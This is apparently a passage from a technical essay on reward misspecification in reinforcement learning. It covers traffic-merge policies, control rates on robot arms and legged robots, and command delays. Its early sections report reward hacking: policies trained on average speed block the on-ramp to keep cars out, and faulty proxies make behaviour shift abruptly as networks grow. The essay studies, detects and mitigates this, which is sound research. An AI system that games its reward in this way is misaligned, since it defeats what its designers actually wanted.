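In steady traffic, whether blocking the ramp reduces total commute time depends on how many cars are waiting there. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) used a small merging scenario with 2,000 cars an hour on the highway and 200 on the ramp. At that rate, a highway car passes every 1.8 seconds. If each saves 7 seconds, highway cars save almost 4 seconds in total for every second the ramp is blocked. A single waiting car loses only one second in that time, so holding it back would reduce total commute time, though it would be unfair to its passengers. But another car reaches the ramp every 18 seconds. Within a minute four are waiting, and from then on the ramp cars lose more time than the highway cars save.

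Four stopped cars would also bring the average speed back down to 20 m/s, so the proxy would reveal the problem if it counted the whole queue. It may not, because Cui and colleagues explain that the average covers only cars inside the simulated road network and leaves out those that can't enter because the road is full. When they trained policies on average speed, the policies kept cars out, which gave the ones already inside more room to accelerate.

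Cui and colleagues recommend rewarding outflow, the number of cars leaving the network per hour, because holding a car outside eventually lowers it. This closes the loophole, but outflow could still favour blocking the ramp in heavy traffic. If letting in 200 ramp cars an hour reduced the highway's own flow from 2,000 to 1,750, total outflow would fall from 2,000 to 1,950. They also mention limiting the longest delay of any car as a possible objective, which would rule out blocking the ramp.

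Average speed is a good measure on a ring road, another common setting in Flow. The number of cars is fixed, so the flow past any point is that number times the cars' average speed, divided by the length of the ring. Once cars can enter and leave, a reward based on average speed becomes exploitable. A reward tested on the ring can therefore fail on a road with a ramp, even if the simulated cars behave exactly like real ones.

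### Nine proxies and larger networks

Pan and colleagues studied nine faulty proxies and varied the size of the policy network by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. The third column shows whether optimising the proxy harmed the true reward, and the last column shows whether behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Harm | Sudden shift |
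|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic policy | Health cost weighted too lightly | no | no |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Video game | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | no | no |
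| Video game | Extra penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk and treatment cost confused | yes | no |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions, and the ramp shows why they are a problem for testing. An engineer who tried a series of small networks would see cars merging every time and the average speed rising slowly, and would have no reason to expect the next larger network to block the ramp. A jump is natural here because there is little middle ground between merging and not merging, but it is still hard to predict.

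### Rounding the accelerations

To vary action resolution, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration $a$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $\varepsilon$:

$$a_\varepsilon = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{round}(a/\varepsilon).$$

If the policy outputs 0.62 m/s², the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and at 0.6 m/s² when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As the steps became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

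The usual explanation is that training can search more policies when actions are finer. The merging scenario in *Stochastic Graph Neural Network-based Value Decomposition for MARL in Internet of Vehicles* (2023) limits accelerations to between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², which allows 7 choices in steps of 0.5 and 31 in steps of 0.1. For five cars under one policy, the coarser steps give about 17,000 combinations at each decision and the finer steps give about 29 million. Every multiple of 0.5 is also a multiple of 0.1, so switching to the finer steps cannot lower the best possible proxy score. If the reward formula is faulty, some of the added policies may score well because of the fault.

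I find this only partly convincing for the traffic result. Stopping on a ramp only requires braking, which even very coarse actions allow. If finer actions had made a better exploit possible, the proxy reward should have risen, but it barely changed. Perhaps many policies earn about the same proxy reward but differ widely in true reward, and training with finer actions happens to find worse ones.

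Rounding may also have protected the true reward by removing small fluctuations in the policy's output. With steps of 0.5, any output between −0.25 and 0.25 becomes zero, so a policy whose output fluctuates slightly still drives at a steady speed. With steps of 0.1, most of the fluctuation reaches the car. The average speed barely changes, but the true reward falls because it penalizes acceleration. This failure would resemble the racing drone's rough motor signals more than a clever new strategy. Plotting commute time and acceleration separately would help distinguish the explanations.

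Finer actions aren't always harmful. If the proxy ranks every available policy in the same order as the true reward does, a larger choice of policies can't lower the best result. Finer actions can help even when the proxy is faulty. For example, a car that controls its acceleration precisely can match the speed of a gap in the traffic and merge without making anyone brake, which improves both average speed and commute time.

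### From coarse training to a continuous machine

Pan and colleagues used the same action resolution in training and testing, so their experiment doesn't cover the case that concerns Da and colleagues, in which a policy trained with coarse actions drives a machine that moves continuously. The result in that case would depend on how the engineers handle the rounding.

If they keep the rounding, the real car receives the same coarse commands as the simulated one, so the real car's resolution makes no difference. If they remove it, each command can change by up to half a step. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the policy's raw output at the end of a ramp is 0.4 m/s². In training, this rounds to zero and the car waits. Without rounding, the car creeps forward and after five seconds is moving into traffic at 2 m/s. This could be dangerous, but the reward formula doesn't cause it, and a policy that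 has stopped learning can't search for new ways to exploit the formula.

The result of Pan and colleagues applies more directly if the engineers retrain the policy with finer actions and keep the old reward. A formula that they tuned with coarse actions may then produce worse behaviour, even though nobody changed it. (The experiment concerns only the size of the actions, not how often the policy chooses them.)

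The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and even the true reward was a formula that the researchers wrote. On a real road, another driver could rear-end a car that has stopped on a ramp. Commute time and acceleration don't measure that danger, so even a policy with a high true reward in this experiment might be unacceptable in real traffic.

### Detecting a bad policy

Since sudden shifts are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies after training. Their detectors rely on a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. Each detector runs an unknown policy, measures how much its actions differ from those the trusted policy would choose in the same situations, and flags it if the difference is large.

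The researchers tested three detectors on five sets of policies. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For policies trained on average speed at the merge, the detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. The best result was 89 per cent, for traffic at a bottleneck, and the worst was 45 per cent, for the pandemic. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one set, so none was reliable enough to use as a safeguard.

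A weakness of this approach is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it merges more skilfully. Conversely, a small difference in actions can add up over time to a very different outcome.

### A proxy that is right for ordinary driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations to explain why anyone would choose such a proxy. They argue that designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose a formula that works for it. When people drive normally, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so that case doesn't affect the correlation.

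They turn this into a definition using a base policy, such as a model of human driving. The formula counts as a proxy if its reward and the true reward are positively correlated ($r > 0$) across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The sign of the correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for only one proxy, average speed at the merge, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for average speed under human-like driving. An engineer can't use either result to predict what will happen under a policy that hasn't been trained yet. Pan and colleagues also saw reward hacking with positively correlated proxies.

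The definition leads to a condition under which a new policy $\pi$ is sure to do better than the base policy $\pi_b$. Let $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ be the average proxy reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The condition is

$$\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma} \;>\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}-1.$$

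Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time the new policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_b(s,a)$ is the base policy's share. $\chi^2$ is zero if the two shares always match, and it grows very fast when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and a human-like base policy spends 0.1 per cent of the time stopped on the ramp. If a new policy raises this to 5 per cent and otherwise drives the same way, $\chi^2$ is 2.4, and the proxy reward must improve by 0.93 standard deviations before the improvement can be trusted. At 50 per cent, $\chi^2$ is about 249 and the required improvement is 9.5 standard deviations. If the base policy never stops on the ramp and the new policy does, no improvement in the proxy reward is large enough.

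Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ during training. A second network estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. These are the median true rewards from five training runs in traffic, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
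| Penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 |
| Penalty on differences in situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed without a penalty produced a result 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the better penalty, it achieved 84 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. A penalty that compared only actions, as the detectors of Pan and colleagues do, worked nearly as well in traffic but did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations.

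These are best cases, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't identify. A related penalty, which compared only situations and used a different measure of distance, had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour also limits how much a policy can improve on the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the caution but calculate it more exactly. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and train the policy against the worst of them. If $p$ is the policy's improvement in proxy reward, in standard deviations, its worst-case improvement in true reward is

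$$r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the true reward that the proxy predicts, and the second is the most that the unpredicted part can subtract. The expression is positive exactly when the condition above holds, so the two methods agree on which policies are safe, though they rank them differently. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. Some advantage was expected, because their method optimises the worst case. They also report higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations.

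Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the formula itself in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train a policy on the proxy and ask a person to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. Someone comparing a run with a blocked ramp to one with ordinary traffic will prefer the ordinary traffic, although the proxy scores the blocked ramp higher. They then train a network on these preferences to learn a correction, add it to the proxy, and repeat the cycle.

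Such a comparison doesn't show whether the blocked ramp scored too high or the ordinary traffic too low. The method tends to lower the rejected run's score, and it leaves the formula mostly unchanged where its ranking already matches the person's. This suits proxies that overrate a few kinds of behaviour, as average speed does. On the benchmark from Pan and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better policies from fewer comparisons with this method than with methods that learn a reward from scratch. People can't reject bad behaviour until it appears in a simulated run, so a policy that starts blocking the ramp only after retraining with a larger network or finer actions would need a new round of comparisons.

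## Robot arms run at different control rates

Most reward formulas produce one reward per decision, so the behaviour they favour can also depend on the control interval, the time between decisions. A formula tuned at 50 decisions a second can favour different behaviour at 200, even in a simulator with perfect physics. Experiments on real arms confirm that the interval matters a great deal, though mostly for reasons other than the reward.

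### Four intervals on one arm

In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) trained policies directly on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The policy controlled the speed of two joints to bring the fingertip to a random target. At each decision, it lost points equal to the remaining distance, and each attempt lasted 4 seconds. The arm's controller takes a command every 8 milliseconds, so when the policy made decisions less often than that, the software repeated the last command. The researchers ran training five times for each setting, and a standard run took 100 minutes of arm movement, or about three hours with resets.

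The arm learned reliably at the standard interval of 40 milliseconds. It did worse at 8, better at 80 and much worse at 160.

I doubt that the discount factor was the main cause of the poor result at 8 milliseconds, though it is an obvious candidate. It stayed at 0.995 per decision throughout, so a point at the end of an attempt was worth 0.61 of an immediate point at 40 milliseconds but only 0.08 at 8. But on a similar task with a real UR5, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, got the best results from one algorithm with a discount whose effective horizon was only about half a second.

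Two other explanations seem more likely. An untrained policy explores by trying random commands, which cancel out when it changes them very often. If a joint moves at its top speed of 0.3 radians a second and picks its direction at random every 40 milliseconds, it typically ends an attempt 7 degrees from its starting point, but only 3 degrees away if it picks every 8 milliseconds. The motors also lag behind their commands. Mahmood and colleagues found that motor signals matched a command best two or three 8-millisecond packets later, and by then a policy running at the shortest interval had already made other decisions.

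Neither explanation involves the reward formula, which had a single term. Giving the distance reward five times as often multiplies every undiscounted total by about five, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The experiment therefore provides evidence about learning but doesn't test for reward mismatch.

Mahmood and colleagues also added random delays. An average delay of 80 milliseconds in updating the action hurt learning considerably, but an average of only 2 milliseconds in sending commands to the arm's controller ruined it. They note that delays in sending commands may disturb how the robot itself operates. A Wi-Fi connection also hurt learning. The gaps between sensor packets ranged from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, compared with 7.8 to 8.6 over a cable.

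### From 50 to 200 decisions a second

A reward with several terms is more likely to fail when the control rate changes. Suppose designers tuned a walking robot's reward at 50 decisions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, and now train the robot at 200 a second, or one every 5 milliseconds.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ decisions, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. That is 2 seconds at the old rate of 50 Hz and 0.5 seconds at the new rate of 200 Hz. At the new rate, a fall two seconds away counts about 2% as much as an immediate one, down from 37%.

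Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the robot earns 0.1 points per decision for running at full speed, loses 100 points for a crash, and always crashes after ten seconds at that speed. At 50 decisions a second, it earns 50 points before the crash and ends with −50, so standing still is better. At 200 decisions a second, it earns 200 points and ends with +100, so the best policy is to run at full speed until it crashes.

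The third change is to the smoothness penalty, which often squares the difference between consecutive commands. If a command rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, the rise consists of 50 changes of 0.02 at the old rate, and their squares add up to 0.02. At the new rate, it consists of 200 changes of 0.005, and their squares add up to 0.005. The penalty for the same smooth motion falls to a quarter of its old value, while the penalty for a sudden jump from 0 to 1 stays at 1 point.

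The remedy is to write the formula in units of time. With $\delta$ for the interval in seconds, designers can multiply every reward that accrues continuously by $\delta$, penalise the rate at which commands change, and rescale the discount:

$$r_t = \delta\left(\rho_t - w\,\Big\lVert\frac{a_t-a_{t-1}}{\delta}\Big\rVert^2\right),\qquad \gamma_{new}=\gamma_{old}^{\,\delta_{new}/\delta_{old}}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the running reward in points per second, $a_t$ is the command, and $w$ is the weight of the smoothness penalty. In the example, $\rho_t$ is 5 and the new discount factor is $0.99^{1/4} = 0.9975$. The crash penalty stays outside the brackets because a crash happens once, regardless of the control rate. The table uses the value of $w$ that matches the original penalty at 50 decisions a second.

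| | 50 a second | 200, old formula | 200, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 2 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Ten-second run ending in a crash | −50 | +100 | −50 |
| Penalty for the steady rise | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for the sudden jump | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row has no perfect fix. No single weight on a squared difference keeps the penalties for both the jump and the smooth motion at their old values, though a higher penalty for the jump is defensible because a jump within 5 milliseconds is four times as fast as one within 20. Penalising the size of each change without squaring it gives a total of 1 for either motion at any rate, so it no longer favours the smooth one. Some rewards need no correction. The progress reward of the Habitat navigation robots adds up to the distance covered, however many steps that takes, although the total from their penalty of 0.01 per step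 does depend on the rate.

None of this affects a policy that has finished training. The reward formula changes meaning when engineers retrain at a different control rate or copy it to a robot that runs at a different rate. The control interval is a clearer case than the delayed and coarse actions that Da and colleagues describe, because the formula's totals change while the physics stays the same.

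The third calculation has some support from practice. Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022), in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*, trained the four-legged ANYmal at rates from 5 to 200 decisions a second. They chose each discount factor so that a reward lost half its weight after 3 seconds. With a fixed factor of 0.98, a reward would have lost half its weight after 6.8 seconds at the slowest rate and 0.17 seconds at the fastest. They also added up rewards at every 2.5-millisecond step of the simulator instead of at every decision. This removed most of the need to retune the reward, but to get similar-looking gaits they still had to slightly adjust the smoothness penalty and the penalty for departing from the normal joint positions at individual rates.

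### What the software multiplies

Robot-learning libraries commonly apply the first correction automatically. By default, mjlab multiplies every reward term by the length of a step, so that a task has the same expected total at 50 and 200 steps a second, according to its documentation page *Rewards*. The same multiplication appears in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* and in the ANYmal training code in Rofunc, another library.

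This works for running rewards, but mjlab also scales the penalty for ending a run by failing, which applies only once. To deduct 100 points for a crash at 50 steps a second, an engineer has to enter a weight of 5,000. At 200 steps a second, the same weight deducts only 25 points. The ten-second run still earns 50 points before the crash, so its total is now +25 and crashing is worthwhile again. The automatic correction keeps the bonus constant but shrinks the penalty, so their ratio changes as much as it would with no correction.

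The smoothness penalty also weakens. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, the comment on this term describes it as penalising the "rate of change" of the actions, but the code squares the plain difference without dividing by the interval. mjlab's version also uses the plain difference, then multiplies the penalty by the step length. Going from 50 to 200 steps a second therefore cuts the total penalty to a sixteenth for the steady rise and to a quarter for the jump, while the reward for speed stays the same. To keep the old penalty for smooth motion, an engineer has to raise the weight sixteenfold.

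These defaults are harmless at the control rate for which the designers tuned the weights. Someone who changes the rate and relies on the automatic scaling could end up with a robot that moves more jerkily and does less to avoid falling.

### Why short intervals stay hard

Correcting the formula doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Farrahi and Mahmood tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, on a simulated two-jointed arm with control intervals from 4 to 64 milliseconds. With its usual settings, PPO learned well at 16 milliseconds but failed at 4. One likely reason is that PPO updates its policy after a fixed number of decisions, and 2,000 decisions cover 32 seconds of experience at 16 milliseconds but only 8 seconds at 4. Collecting proportionally more decisions before each update restored much of the performance.

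Rescaling the discount was less successful. It helped at longer intervals but hurt both algorithms at shorter ones, so Farrahi and Mahmood recommend it for PPO only when the interval grows. For SAC, the best discount factor at 16 milliseconds was about 0.851, which gives a horizon of a tenth of a second. The usual 0.99 gives a horizon of 1.6 seconds, which was already too long for this task, and rescaling preserves it. For balancing a double pendulum, the best value was 0.9987, a horizon of about 12 seconds. Farrahi and Mahmood scored policies by their undiscounted total, so the discount in their experiments was an aid to training and not part of the goal. That may be why the best horizon varied so much between tasks.

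On the real arm, PPO with its usual settings did much worse at a 10-millisecond control interval than at 40, and increasing the batch from 400 to 1,600 decisions recovered the lost performance. SAC also needed its discount adjusted. When the interval rose from 40 to 120 milliseconds, the usual discount of 0.99 performed poorly. The value tuned at 40 milliseconds, 0.9227, helped a little, and rescaling it to $0.9227^3 = 0.786$ restored almost all of the earlier performance. The rescaling rule seems sound if someone has first found a good horizon for the task.

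There is also a mathematical obstacle. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, choose actions by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ for one interval and following the policy afterwards. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that these estimates lose their dependence on the action as the interval shrinks. Let $V(s)$ be the value of following the policy from the start, $r$ the reward per second and $\gamma$ the discount per second. Then

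$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta + \gamma^{\delta}\,V(s') = V(s) + O(\delta),$$

where $s'$ is the state one interval later and $O(\delta)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta$. In a very short interval the robot earns almost nothing and hardly moves, so every action leads to nearly the same total. (The proof assumes that values change smoothly from state to state. They don't where the best behaviour switches abruptly, for example where a pendulum needs one more swing to get upright.)

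Suppose a robot's state is worth 10 points and a wrong command loses 1 point for every second it lasts. A wrong command that lasts for one decision then lowers $Q$ by 0.02 at 50 decisions a second and by 0.005 at 200. A network whose estimates are off by about 0.01 will usually rank the better command higher at 50 decisions a second, but will often fail to at 200.

Tallec and colleagues' remedy is to learn the difference separately and divide it by the interval:

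$$A(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\delta}.$$

In the example, $A$ is −1 for the wrong command at either rate. One network learns $V$ and another learns $A$, with $A$ fixed at zero for the policy's own action so that the split between them is unique. The learning rates shrink in proportion to the interval. The method also explores with random noise that persists over time, because fresh random choices at every decision provably average out as the interval shrinks, as the arm's random commands would.

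They compared the method with DDPG, a standard method, on five simulated control tasks. The new method coped well with different intervals on a pendulum and two walking robots, and less clearly on a running robot. The results for balancing a pole were too noisy to interpret. DDPG got worse or more erratic at short intervals on several tasks, even though its discount was already rescaled. A second version of the standard methods, which also rescaled rewards and learning rates, did slightly worse still. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) similarly reports that multiplying rewards by the interval brought no improvement when intervals were irregular. Multiplication keeps the balance between a running reward and a one-off penalty, but it doesn't make the better action easier to find.

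*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of engine control, points out that when the horizon is fixed in seconds, a shorter interval between actions puts many more of them inside it. This makes it harder for the algorithm to work out which actions contributed to a reward. *EvoControl* avoids part of this problem by pairing a slow policy with a fast controller trained by a different method.

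### The case for deciding less often

Gangapurwala and colleagues argue that walking robots don't need fast decisions. Their ANYmal robot walked at 1.5 metres a second with 8 decisions a second, while a simple tracking controller drove the joints towards each target at a higher rate. They also measured in simulation how much motor delay each policy could tolerate before it failed.

| Decisions a second | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
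|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tolerated delay (ms) | 90 | 90 | 65 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Their explanation is that at a slow rate the joints nearly reach their targets before the next decision, so what the policy senses depends little on how the motors got there, and errors in the simulated motors matter less. On the real robot, the policy that made 200 decisions a second tracked its targets so aggressively that the joints vibrated, while policies that made 25 or fewer caused no vibration. Slow policies transferred even when they were trained without the learned model of the motors, though they walked less smoothly. Hwangbo and colleagues had earlier trained an ANYmal policy that ran at 200 decisions a second. When they trained it with idealised motors instead of a learned model, the real robot shook its limbs violently and fell before completing a step.

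Fast policies can close much of the gap with slow ones if they get more information. On simulated stairs, a policy with a map of the terrain succeeded in 86 per cent of runs at 10 decisions a second and in 52 per cent at 200. When the policy also received a short history of joint positions and speeds, and was trained with randomized physics, it succeeded in 94 per cent of runs at 10 decisions a second and in 95 per cent at 200. A slow rate is thus an easy way to tolerate a poor motor model, but not the only one.

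The control rate can also be too low. At 5 decisions a second, the real ANYmal could walk only slowly because it reacted too late to recover when it became unstable. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) reports a similar loss of performance after lengthening the interval between decisions from 32 to 128 milliseconds. One method largely kept its performance, but the others dropped more clearly, since a poor decision now affected four times as much of the motion. The lowest workable rate depends on the machine. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), a simulated two-legged robot learned stably with as few as 3 decisions a second, which the paper attributes to the stability of walking on two legs in that task.

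### Repeated actions and action chunks

A policy can also choose its own interval. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *TARC*, trained policies that output a command together with the number of steps to hold it. The reward for such a decision is

$$R=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-c,$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a small fee for each decision. The next decision is discounted by $\gamma^n$, which is the rescaling rule again. The sum is essential. If the software paid a running bonus once per decision, the policy could earn more simply by deciding more often.

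The size of the penalty for each decision also matters. On a simulated Unitree Go1, the small four-legged robot from the DrEureka experiments, a penalty of 0.001 or less had no effect on the decision rate, 0.005 lowered the rate without hurting task performance, and 0.05 or more made the task reward collapse. An engineer can instead set a limit on the number of decisions and use a multiplier that adjusts the penalty to meet it, as with the safety limits for walking robots.

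On the real Go1, the adaptive policy made about 18 decisions a second and earned more task reward than a policy that made 50. When the robot was pushed, the adaptive policy raised its rate from 16.7 to 50 until the robot was stable again. In simulation, policies with a fixed rate of 20 did about as well on average, but their scores ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 between training runs, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the adaptive ones. Adapting the rate therefore seems to have made training more consistent than a slower rate alone did. It helped a remote-controlled car less, since a fixed slow rate earned about the same reward in simulation.

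Large vision-language-action models have another reason to decide rarely, because each decision requires a slow pass through a big network. Many of them output an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it consults the model again. The model $\pi_0$, for example, can output up to 50 actions at once. Sukhija and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small network to steer it and to choose how much of each chunk to use. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the system used 32 actions per chunk on average and succeeded as often as with a fixed 20, with 38 per cent fewer passes. A fixed 32 did worse. (Each success rate came from only ten attempts per trained policy.)

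Engineers can change the speed of a chunk after training. *FreeSpeed* (2026) resamples the predicted actions to run a policy at 0.2 to 4 times its original speed. At a setting of 3, it makes each movement up to 2.7 times as long when the predicted movements agree in direction, and closer to the original length when they don't. It does not retrain the policy, so a penalty on speed or jerk in the original training would not guarantee slow or smooth motion at the new speed.

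While a robot holds an action or works through a chunk, it doesn't respond to anything new. When the Go1 stood still, it made 16.7 decisions a second and held each command for 60 milliseconds, so it could take that long to start responding to a push. Some versions of the policy could hold a command for 200 milliseconds. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit safety limit. If the reward doesn't penalize a dangerous state, it doesn't train the policy to read the sensors more often as the robot gets close to one.

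## Robots whose commands take effect late

A robot that drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s² needs $1.5^2/(2\times3)=0.375$ metres to stop. In its simulator, every command takes effect immediately. The reward gives one point per metre covered, with later points counting slightly less, and subtracts 10 points for hitting the wall. Stopping short of the wall loses distance, and slowing down gradually delays points, so the best policy in the simulator is to drive at full speed and brake at the last moment, 0.375 metres from the wall.

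The real brakes respond 80 milliseconds after the command. In that time the robot travels 0.12 metres at full speed, which leaves 0.255 metres for braking. It hits the wall at $\sqrt{1.5^2-2\times3\times0.255}\approx0.85$ m/s.

### The same reward with the delay in the simulator

If the simulator had included the delay, the same reward would have favoured braking earlier. A policy that braked at 0.375 metres would have lost 10 points in training, and the best policy would have sent the command at 0.495 metres. The engineers don't need to know the exact delay. If they make every delay from 0 to 80 milliseconds equally likely in the simulator, a policy that always allows for the longest one stops 6 cm short on average and loses 0.06 points. Any collision penalty above 0.12 points makes this the best policy, and the penalty here is 10.

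The real robot also scores badly on the proxy reward, because it loses 10 points for the collision. Comparing the two runs' scores on that reward therefore places the fault in the simulator's physics. Engineers could still fix the problem through the reward, by penalising the robot for coming within 12 cm of the wall. That works at 1.5 m/s. At 3 m/s, the robot travels 24 cm during the delay, so with a 12 cm margin it hits the wall at 0.85 m/s again. Simulating the delay makes the margin grow with speed, and nobody has to calculate by how much.

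Delays on real robots have many sources. Aljalbout and colleagues list late or lost messages between computers, filters hidden in a motor's firmware, and a lag of hundreds of microseconds in the electronics that drive the motors. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) mention a robot vehicle whose brakes responded after a significant delay. Todd Hester and Peter Stone gave the vehicle's learning algorithm a short history of recent events so that it could learn the effect of the delay.

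### What the policy has to remember

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, apart from chance. A delay breaks this assumption. For example, a policy that sees only position and speed can't distinguish between two robots that match on both, even if one is about to slow down because it has already sent a brake command.

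With a delay of $d$ steps, the remedy is to add the commands that are still on their way to the state:

$$x_t=(s_t,\;a_{t-d},\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The next physical state depends on $s_t$ and the oldest command in the list, and the new command $a_t$ joins the end of the list. Together, $x_t$ and $a_t$ contain everything needed to predict $x_{t+1}$, so the Markov property holds again and ordinary algorithms apply.

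Including the pending commands makes the problem larger. If the robot can choose among $|A|$ commands, a delay of $d$ steps turns each physical state into $|A|^d$ states. With five commands, a delay of four steps gives 625 states for each physical state, and a delay of eight gives 390,625. This matters most for methods that keep a separate estimate for every state. A neural network only needs more inputs, such as 48 extra numbers for a robot with twelve joints and a delay of four steps, though it still has to learn what they mean. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, note that researchers in 2008 considered the approach intractable. For delays that vary, they store as many commands as the longest possible delay requires, together with the current delays.

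A small example shows what goes wrong without this memory. A robot is 1 cm off its path, and at each step it sends a correction equal to the error it sees. The table gives the error in centimetres.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step of delay | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
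| Two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two steps, with memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two steps of delay, a robot that doesn't remember its past commands sends the same correction three times before the first takes effect, so it overshoots and then overcorrects in the other direction. The errors grow without limit, and so does the loss under any reward that penalises them. A robot that remembers its commands sends one correction and waits for it to take effect. A policy without memory can also settle if it corrects only a quarter of the error each time. Training in a simulator that includes the delay would favour a gentler policy like this without any change to the reward.

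Another option is to predict the robot's present state and act on that prediction. Da and colleagues describe a method that does this by applying a learned model of the physics once for each pending command. The model's errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one, so another method they describe predicts across the whole delay in a single step.

### Blame for the wrong command

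A robot may sense late, act late, or receive its reward late. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, concentrates on late sensing and acting. Both have the same effect on the braking robot. A 40-millisecond delay in the camera and another in the brakes together also add 0.12 metres to its stopping distance. A late reward is different because it affects only learning.

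During training, a delay in acting can make an algorithm attribute a reward or penalty to the wrong command. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the delayed reward as $r(s_t,a_{t-n})$, where $n$ is the delay in steps. The reward immediately after a command therefore doesn't depend on that command. Suppose the braking robot trains with the delay but its algorithm doesn't account for it. The last command before each collision is "brake", so the algorithm first attributes the 10-point loss to braking near a wall. The actual mistake was a "drive" command several steps earlier. Because algorithms also count later rewards, they eventually attribute some of the loss to that command, but the signal is noisier.

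Ramstedt and colleagues' algorithm, DCAC, takes advantage of the delay. If a command needs five steps to affect anything the robot senses, a recorded run of up to five steps would have looked the same under the current policy, apart from the list of pending commands. DCAC replaces the commands in that list with those the current policy would have sent. It can then use several steps of old rewards as if they came from the current policy, which lets it connect a reward to the command that caused it.

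### What delays cost in simulation

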